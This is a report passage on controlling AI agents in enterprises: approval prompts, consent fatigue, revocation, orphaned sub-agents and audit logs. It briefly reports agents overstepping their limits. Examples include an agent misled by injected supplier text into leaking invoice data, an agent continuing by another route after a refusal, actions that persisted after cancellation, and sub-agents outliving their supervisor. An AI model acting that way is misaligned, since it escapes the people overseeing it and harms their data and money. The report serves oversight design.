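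Critics make two arguments, and the one that is much easier to accept appears in a reader's comment on NIST's post: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." This is true of the retailer's 40-euro overpayments, where every agent had the right to issue the refund, and of the 14 AgentDojo attacks that looked like the user's real task. Permissions also can't make an agent do its job. In SudoBench, models failed 37% of authorised requests even with an ideal blocker.

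The existing standards may still be the right foundation, though they need additions. Muruaga designed his history-dependent rules to work on top of OAuth. A policy service could apply similar rules through AuthZEN if the gateway sent it the session's history with each request.

Some proposals go further and call for a new architecture for agents. Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that systems designed for people and service accounts don't extend cleanly to agents. It wants to treat agents as a third kind of actor with their own authorisation model. Hushmesh, also responding to NIST's post, argues that anyone who trusts an agent also has to trust the administrators, servers and keys of the organisation that runs it. When agents from several companies work together, each company depends on all the others in this way. Hushmesh proposes linking agents, people and their authority cryptographically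 so that others can verify these dependencies.

This argument is most convincing for agents that cross company boundaries. The retailer can't check who administers the computer that runs Ines's agent, and NIST has left outside agents for a possible later stage of its project. The argument is weaker inside one company, because that company already controls the login service, the agents and most of the systems they use. Aegis Labs and Hushmesh both promote their own designs, just as many supporters of the existing standards sell products based on those standards.

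The PocketOS and Drift cases both support NIST's advice on narrow access, but past incidents can't settle the dispute. Incidents like these mostly show what happens when a company neglects the basics, and the critics' claim is about what would still go wrong even if the company handled them well.

A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks and attacks under two arrangements. The first would make full use of existing standards, with a separate token for each refund, permissions that narrow at every hop, and a policy service that knows the session's history. The second would use one of the proposed new architectures. Researchers would count the harmful actions that succeeded and the legitimate tasks that failed, first inside one company and then between companies with no shared login service. If the new architecture prevented more harm between companies without blocking more useful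 work, the critics would have a strong case there. If it did no better in either setting, there would be little reason to replace standards that companies already have and mostly underuse. NIST's laboratory could run the first half of this test, if it published the attacks that succeeded as well as the configuration that worked.

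## Human approval and the power to revoke

Access controls cannot stop an agent from issuing a mistaken refund that its permissions allow. A company can catch such mistakes by having a person approve the agent's actions in advance. It also needs a way to revoke the agent's access after something goes wrong.

### Consent, approval and revocation

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish a grant of authority from an approval, which permits a sensitive operation or extends the grant. On screen, both may be a button marked "Allow". The retailer's finance team has to make four kinds of decision about its agent:

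| Decision | Example | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to a connection | Elif lets the agent use the payment system | All use of a system she refuses to connect | A wrong refund after she connects it |
| Approval of one action | Elif confirms a €60 refund for order 7141 | That refund, if she spots the mistake | Harm that arises from several actions together |
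| Approval of a plan | Elif agrees to 40 listed refunds | Refunds outside the list, if the harness enforces it | A mistake in the list |
| Revocation | An administrator withdraws the agent's access | Further refunds, once every system applies the change | Refunds already paid |

People approve an agent's connections before it has done anything, when they know least about what it will do. *AI Agents in the Enterprise*, a white paper from Okta, which sells identity software, describes support staff who quickly accept every request for access to customer records, orders, payments and messages because the agent can't work otherwise. Their consent shows that they want to use the agent, but not that they have considered each permission.

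Approving actions one at a time has the same weakness as checking permissions one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text in a supplier's note misleads the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is a permitted recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

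### How often people approve the wrong thing

Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST use the term "consent fatigue" for the habit of approving requests without reading them. They compare it to a known attack in which the attacker sends someone login prompts until the person accepts one to make the prompts stop.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported 93%. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in a hundred were dangerous.

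Experiments that include requests people should refuse are more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Hossain and colleagues had volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

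| Study | Share of requests that people should have refused | Share of those they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 86.4% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |

The studies used different people and tasks, but the worst result came from the study where danger was rarest. That study also most resembles a real refund queue, where perhaps one request in a thousand is wrong.

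Anthropic published its figures to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated reviewer. Its testers had no projects of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own work might be more careful. But the testers also got worse within sessions, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Low stakes don't explain that decline, because the stakes were the same throughout.

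Some people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. Some reports involved both problems.

Standing rules made matters worse in Yan's study. One group chose in advance whether to always allow actions such as spending money or deleting something, never allow them, or have the agent ask first. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but 60.4% of the overreaching actions went ahead. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for.

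Volunteers in a study by Hossain and colleagues approved fewer unsafe requests when they had better information. They approved 55.0% when they saw a short description, 32.5% when they also saw the user's original restriction and a full log, and 24.2% when the screen stated the combined effect of the agent's steps. The last improvement could be due to chance, since each version had only 20 participants. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds when the screen stated the combined effect, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

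A model can also review an agent's actions. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the commands that its testers saw, and it isn't subject to fatigue. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### The cost of reviewing refunds

The retailer's website agent issues 3,000 refunds a day. At one minute each, reviewing them all would take 50 hours, or more than six eight-hour shifts. Reviewing only the largest 4%, or 120 refunds, would take two hours. The retailer can't know which refunds are the largest until the day is over, so it would set an amount above which a refund has to wait for approval.

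This rule works well for catching a single expensive mistake, such as a 600-euro refund for a 60-euro lamp. It also gives the reviewer a chance to find the 40-euro fault, which affects large and small refunds alike. A reviewer who compares each amount with the order should notice the fault almost immediately, but one who only considers whether the customer deserves a refund may miss it. Even if the reviewer notices it, the other 2,880 customers will still receive too much unless the reviewer can stop the agent.

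The reviewer never sees most identity errors, because they don't depend on the refund amount. If the agent makes three a day, the reviewer will see one about every eight days. The rule also misses a large refund that the agent splits into five small ones. A refund that the agent wrongly refuses never enters the queue, and neither does a reply that gives Ines another customer's address.

Reviewing another 30 refunds, chosen at random, would take an extra half an hour a day. If a fault affects a tenth of all refunds, the sample has a 96% chance of including at least one affected refund. For faults that affect one refund in a thousand, the chance is only 3%, so the retailer needs automatic checks for those.

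Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company slows the agent down, pauses less important agents or adds reviewers. Without such a limit, reviewers would have less time to check each refund during a busy sales period.

### Approval settings and approved plans

In OpenAI's workspace agents, the default setting for actions that write to an app is "Always ask". Depending on the app, a builder can change this to "Never ask" or use "Custom approval" to set rules for particular write actions, according to OpenAI's help page. The retailer might require approval for refunds but let the agent add notes to orders without it. The settings cover write actions, so they don't limit what the agent can read.

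Unattended runs give builders a reason to override the default and choose "Never ask". A builder might do this so that the Friday reconciliation can finish at 2 a.m., but it removes the check when nobody is watching the run. It would be safer to have the night run prepare the payments and leave them for Elif to approve in the morning.

Fisher and Galluzzo mention approved "flight plans" as a possible way to reduce consent fatigue. The user approves a plan once instead of answering a prompt at every step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two versions. In a design called ACE, the user makes one decision on an abstract plan. The coding agent Devin requests approval for its plan and again when it submits the finished code.

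Some evidence suggests that people read plans more carefully than permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. However, a user may reject a safe plan because another approach would be better, so the 39% doesn't show how many dangerous plans people catch.

A plan also has to be specific enough to enforce. Almost any refund fits "clear the overdue refunds", but if Elif approves 40 listed orders, an amount for each and payment to the original cards, the harness can block everything else. Zhou and Zhang point out, however, that agents often discover what a task requires only after starting it. If the agent finds a forty-first overdue order, it should ask Elif to extend the plan, and if this happens often, she will be back to answering frequent prompts.

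### When approval makes someone accountable

Human approval appeals to companies because it attaches a name to each action, but Fisher and Galluzzo argue that reflexive approval undermines the accountability it should provide. An approval counts as a decision only if the reviewer understands the action, has time to consider it, can refuse it, and is the right person to decide.

How well reviewers understand a request depends heavily on what the screen shows. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers answered 57.1% of comprehension questions correctly with the ordinary prompt and 81.7% when they saw the combined effect. Reviewers also need enough time, which depends on the company's staffing. If refunds double during a sale and the reviewer still has two hours, the time for each decision halves to 30 seconds.

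People can find it hard to refuse an agent's requests, and a refusal may not stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks and found that actions could still take effect after somebody had paused, rejected or cancelled a run.

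The right reviewer has both the authority and the knowledge to decide. Ruth's approval of a refund carries little weight because she isn't allowed to issue refunds. Marco is allowed to issue them, but if he approves his own request, nobody else has checked it. Asking Ines to confirm her refund can catch a misunderstanding about what she wants, but she has no reason to protect the retailer's money.

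The retailer can test whether its reviewers are a real safeguard by placing known errors in the approval queue and counting how many they catch, as Reid and colleagues suggest. They also say reviewers need the power to stop an agent, withdraw its tools and reverse actions it has staged. If reviewers approve most of the planted errors, their names in the record show only who clicked "approve", and responsibility lies largely with whoever designed the queue.

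### Revoking access step by step

Suppose the retailer learns at 10:00 that a stranger has taken over Marco's account. The finance agent is working on 40 refunds requested from that account and has handed some of them to refund agents. To stop the refunds, the retailer has to do five things:

1. Disable Marco's account, so that nobody can log in with it or obtain new tokens through it.
2. Cancel the tokens that the agents already hold, or wait for them to expire.
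3. Notify every system that accepts those tokens.
4. Interrupt the task that is already running.
5. Stop the refund agents that received part of it.

If the finance agent works through its own accounts, an administrator also has to suspend the agent or at least cancel everything it is doing for Marco. OpenAI lets administrators suspend workspace agents.

A credential may keep working after the screen shows it as deleted. *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) reports ten trials by the security vendor Aikido. Deleted keys kept working for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, because the deletion reached Google's servers at different times. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests still succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Newer keys for Google's Gemini models stopped working after about a minute, and service account keys after about five seconds.

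Google first declined to fix the delay, then reopened the report on 22 May as a top-priority bug. If the retailer's payment system took 16 minutes to reject a cancelled credential, the website agent could issue 33 more refunds. With a five-second delay, it would probably issue none.

Sending a revocation notice doesn't prove that every system has acted on it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose authority is stored at eight gateways. Two receivers each pass notices to four of the gateways, so if one receiver never gets the notice, half the gateways will keep accepting the agent's requests. The retailer can test each gateway by sending a harmless request under the old authority. A refusal is good evidence of revocation only if the gateway still accepts valid requests, since otherwise it may be out of service.

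When a company revokes an agent's authority, it also needs to notify the outsiders who deal with the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, under common law, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith, unaware that its authority has ended. If a retailer withdraws a purchasing agent's authority at 10:00 and a supplier unaware of the change accepts the agent's order at 10:05, the retailer may still have to pay.

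Interrupting the task is difficult because the program that started it may have already passed some of the work to other programs. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and detects that the program has exited, but a queue has already accepted a message that another program can still act on. In the paper's tests, which used no real outside services, such late actions went through when the controller only cancelled the task or only withdrew authority at its source. They failed when the system carrying out the action also rejected any action that relied on the old authority. For the retailer, that means having the payment system itself block all refunds that depend on Marco's authority.

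### Orphaned agents

Stopping the finance agent doesn't necessarily stop the refund agents it started. Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running unmonitored after someone terminates the agent supervising them. They recommend recursive shutdown, in which a supervising agent passes the stop signal to every agent below it.

A supervisor that has crashed can't pass on a signal, so Reid and colleagues also recommend giving each agent a limited lifespan. A refund agent that starts at 9:55 with a 15-minute limit will stop by 10:10 even if no signal reaches it. Limits on the number of agents and the resources they may use reduce the damage they can do before then.

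A shared refund agent is harder to deal with because it may be working for Elif as well as Marco. Shutting it down would interrupt her legitimate refunds, but leaving it running could let Marco's refunds continue under her authority. Zhu and Wang propose stopping everything that depends on the withdrawn authority, and letting work continue only if another person's current authority covers it. Elif's own refunds can therefore proceed, while the 40 from Marco's account need a new request from someone entitled to make it.

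If a system doesn't answer, Zhu and Wang's method reports the result as "indeterminate" instead of assuming success after a time limit. The retailer would then have to keep those refunds blocked and check the payment records for any that went out after 10:00.

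## Audit: showing who asked, who authorised and who acted

The payment records will show which refunds went out after 10:00, but they may not show which were requested from Marco's account. If the agent paid them all through one service account, Marco's refunds look the same as Elif's. The retailer can tell them apart only if it recorded who asked for each one.

### Logs, attribution, proof and explanation

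A log is a list of events that software records as they happen, with entries such as "14:04, finance agent refunded 60 euros". Attribution means tracing that refund to the person who requested it, the grant of authority that permitted it and the agent that carried it out. This often takes more than one log.

Non-repudiation requires evidence that a party cannot credibly deny. Suppose the log records that Elif asked for a refund, and she denies it. An ordinary log entry doesn't prove that she asked, because an administrator could have edited it. A digital signature made with a key that only Elif controls would be much harder to deny. Even then, a thief might have used her key, or the screen might have shown her a different request from the one she signed.

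Logging software can make later edits detectable by storing a short fingerprint with each entry:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function whose output changes if any part of its input does. Anyone who alters an old entry also has to replace its fingerprint and all the later ones. An administrator with control of the whole log could do that, so somebody else must keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. The chain also can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

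It is harder to find out why the agent acted. A log can record what the model read and wrote next, but not which part of the text led to the refund. If the model is asked to explain itself afterwards, as at PocketOS, its answer is more generated text, not a record of the cause. The retailer would learn more by running the task several times in a sandbox, with and without a suspect document, and comparing the results.

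NIST's concept paper treats much of this as unsolved. Booth and colleagues asked reviewers how agents could log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", how to ensure non-repudiation for an agent's actions, and how to connect those actions to a human's authorisation. The paper also proposes work on linking actions to the agent's own identity and tracking where prompts and input data came from, which would supply part of the evidence. Intent is the most difficult item, because a chain of fingerprints can help prove that nobody changed the reason an agent gave, but not that the reason was correct when the agent wrote it.

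### What an investigator needs

Suppose a customer reports that the lamp from order 7141 arrived broken. An employee opens a support ticket but types the order number as 7114. Elif tells the finance agent to pay the refund on that ticket, and the agent sends 60 euros to the customer who placed order 7114.

| Field | What it should establish | Entry for this refund |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Who asked | Elif, with her permanent user ID |
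| Agent and version | Which agent acted, under which instructions | Finance agent, version 12 |
| Grant of authority | What permitted the action | Permission to create refunds |
| Source of the instruction | Which text led to the action | Elif's message and the support ticket |
| Tool call | What the agent requested | Refund order 7114, €60 |
| Affected record | What changed | Order 7114 and its payment |
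| Approval | Who confirmed the action, and what they saw | None required below €100 |
| Result | What actually happened | Paid at 14:04 |

The permanent ID matters because people can change their display names, which is how a researcher took over the agent Ash. The version lets the retailer find other refunds made under the same instructions and, if an edit to version 12 had caused a fault, separate the affected refunds from earlier ones. "None required" is more useful than a blank, which could mean that nobody approved the refund or that the software failed to record the approval.

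The tool call and its result need separate fields because a call can fail, or succeed without the agent receiving confirmation. If the agent retries after an unconfirmed success, the retailer may pay twice.

### One refund, three log entries

The payment system's entry depends on whose authority the agent used. Simplified, the possibilities are:

```text
Impersonation
14:04:12 account=elif action=refund order=7114 eur=60 result=paid

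Delegation
14:04:12 subject=elif actor=finance-agent scope=refunds.create
         action=refund order=7114 eur=60 result=paid

Agent identity
14:04:12 account=svc-finance-agent action=refund order=7114
         eur=60 result=paid
```

| Arrangement | What the entry shows | Main question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Elif's account issued the refund | Did Elif or an agent do it? |
| Delegation | The finance agent issued it under Elif's authority | Did Elif ask for this particular refund? |
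| Agent identity | The finance agent's account issued it | Who asked? |

Under impersonation, Elif could blame the agent for a refund she issued herself, or take the blame for one the agent issued. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of surveyed organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity.

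Delegation gives the best entry of the three, but Elif's token covers refunds in general, so it doesn't show that she meant order 7141. None of the entries mentions the ticket, so an investigator with only the payment log could easily blame the model for an employee's typing error.

### Joining the records

A service account makes the agent visible but can hide the requester. The harness knows who asked, so it needs to pass on an identifier that both logs store:

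```text
Harness log
14:03:40 request=r-8815 requester=elif source=ticket-3302
         agent=finance-agent version=12

Payment log
14:04:12 request=r-8815 account=svc-finance-agent
         action=refund order=7114 eur=60 result=paid
```

An investigator can now go from the payment to Elif's request and then to the ticket. Without the shared identifier, the investigator has to match the entries by time. If a refund could belong to any request within a two-minute window, the investigator has about two requests to choose from for the finance agent and about four for the website agent. A batch that Elif requests at noon and the agent pays overnight is even harder to match.

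According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each event has a field that marks the actor as an AI agent. Events from an agent session also include the session's identifier. Enterprise owners can view 180 days of these events.

Joining the logs can also expose a stolen credential. If a refund from the service account has no matching request in the harness log, someone may be using the account without going through the agent. The request could also have gone unlogged, so the mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove theft.

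### Claude Tag

Claude Tag's records are in several places. The Activity page, which only an organisation's owners can open, covers scheduled work, saved memory and network events. It shows who created each scheduled routine. For everything else, Anthropic now says there is "no per-action log of every task and who asked".

Anthropic earlier described more audit information than its current documentation does. Its launch announcement in June mentioned a log of who requested each task. A support article, *What is Claude Tag?*, describes an Audit view listing every scheduled and one-time task and all network calls made under the agent's identity. The current documentation is safer to rely on, and a company that planned its investigations around the older descriptions should check what it can retrieve.

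The record of network calls also has gaps. An earlier version of Anthropic's audit documentation, *Review what Claude Tag has done*, said that the hourly export left out traffic from MCP and from Git, which tracks changes to code. The current version calls the export "best effort" and says that a request can go through without appearing in it. Administrators therefore have to check the connected service's own log before concluding that Claude did not make a request.

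If Elif had asked Claude for the refund in a channel, the investigator would find the service account in the payment system's log and her message in the Slack thread, which anyone in the channel can read. For a payment system, the documentation describes no link between the log entry and the thread. GitHub is the exception, because Claude's pull requests link back to the thread.

Customers on the Enterprise plan can also retrieve session transcripts through Anthropic's *Compliance API*. A transcript includes prompts, Claude's replies, tool calls and their results, so it could show the mistyped number in the ticket. The investigator should also search for Elif's name, because Anthropic says any work done through her personal connectors appears under it.

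### OpenAI's workspace agents

OpenAI puts more of the record in one place. Its compliance logs cover changes to an agent, the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, calls to connected apps, triggers, and use of memory. OpenAI also offers traces of every run and a history of changes to each agent's configuration.

Elastic, whose software imports these logs, lists their fields, which include the agent's version, the connector and action, whether the agent classified the call as needing confirmation, how the call ended, and an identifier shared by all events in the same run. Other fields record the requester's display name and the schedule or other trigger that started the run. The requester's user ID is included only "when available", and an entry with a display name but no user ID would be weak evidence of who asked.

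The agent log's listed fields include the name of an action but not its arguments, so an entry might show that the agent issued a refund without showing which order it chose. A separate application log includes the input sent to connected apps. The investigator may need both logs and the payment system's own record. If the agent used a shared connection, the payment system will show only the shared account, and only OpenAI's records can link the refund to Elif.

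OpenAI limits its compliance platform to Enterprise and Edu customers, according to its *Compliance API documentation*, although it also sells workspace agents to Business customers. A workspace owner or administrator can grant access to individual categories of log, but only an owner can grant access to conversation messages or compliance data in general.

The platform keeps logs for 30 days, so its customers have to download them to keep them longer. If the person who placed order 7141 complains after six weeks, the payment system may still have its entry while the record of Elif's request is gone. OpenAI's logs are append-only, so nobody can edit an event once it is logged. However, they can deliver the same event twice, so an investigator must remove duplicates before counting refunds.

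### How many companies can trace their agents?

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), published by Help Net Security in October, covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. It reports that at 70% of their organisations, AI now decides or acts in matters that a person had to approve a year earlier. The article's summary describes this as agents acting "without human sign-off", which sounds broader than the finding. An organisation counts towards the 70% even if it removed approval from a few minor actions and still requires it for every payment.

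Only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, while 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems. The gap is partly due to wording, since a company that can trace 99% of its agents' actions should still answer no to the stricter question about every action. That question is more useful, though, because the missing 1% could include the deletion that an investigator most needs to trace.

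Illumio published the report, whose respondents came from 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can communicate, and its report urges companies to limit what AI can reach. With 1,100 respondents, random sampling error would be about three percentage points. A larger uncertainty is whether the respondents know what their logs contain, since many companies discover a missing field only when they look for it.

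Other vendors' surveys give broadly similar results despite different questions. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 46% in the EMA survey could not easily produce a complete 30-day audit trail for a specific agent. These are all self-reports, and nobody seems to have checked them by giving companies an action to trace.

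### Would complete logs make an agent safe?

Being able to audit everything agents do doesn't by itself justify giving them more freedom. Even if the retailer recorded all eight fields for every action, the log would come too late to prevent a loss like the one at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

OpenAI aims to add 99% of events to its logs within 30 minutes. The retailer's website agent issues about 62 refunds in that time. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes its Compliance API, which retrieves records after events occur, from inference hooks, which let a customer's security server reject a prompt before the model processes it.

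A misuse of valid authority can also look normal in a log. When the retailer's agents overpaid every refund by 40 euros, each log entry would have shown an authorised agent, a real customer and a successful payment. An auditor who checked only permissions would have approved all 3,000 of the website agent's faulty refunds.

The logs are a new store of sensitive data. If the finance agent answers Elif's question about salaries in a private message, the transcript may contain the pay of all twelve employees. An administrator with access to transcripts could read figures that the payroll system would not show them. OpenAI's conversation logs include messages from chats that users have locked with a PIN, because the PIN controls access only within ChatGPT. A company that exports its logs to a monitoring service creates another copy to protect. The thieves in the Drift case searched customer data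 for passwords, and agents' transcripts could contain passwords too.

The retailer could reduce this risk by logging a reference to the payroll record instead of the salaries. The investigator would then have to pass the payroll system's own access checks to see the salaries. But salaries change, so the payroll system also has to keep the version that the agent read. Otherwise the investigator could see today's salaries without knowing what the agent told Elif.

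Even a perfect log is of little use if nobody reads it. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an average of 15 hours for detection and response, based on the security vendor Trellix's survey of 600 chief information security officers.

These objections show that logs aren't enough, but logs are still necessary. A program can read the entries as they arrive and compare each refund with the order total. If it stopped the website agent after half an hour, the 40-euro fault would cost about 2,500 euros instead of 120,000.

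They also make repair possible. The retailer can use the version field to list every customer it overpaid, and the affected-record field to find what the agent changed. In the case of the mistyped ticket, the retailer needs to recover 60 euros from the wrong customer and refund the customer with the broken lamp, who is still waiting. It might not notice the missing refund unless it links the payment to Elif's original request.

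Finally, the retailer needs logs to assign responsibility fairly. If it had only the payment entry, it might blame Elif or the agent. The joined records show that an employee mistyped the order number, Elif requested the refund on that ticket, and the agent didn't check the number against the customer. They don't show how much each of these should count. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome, and the security chief for the limits on its access and the means of stopping it. The retailer has to agree on such a division before anything goes wrong, because afterwards everyone involved will have a reason to prefer a different one.

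It can also test the records in advance by picking an old refund at random and asking an employee who didn't build the agent to fill in all eight fields.
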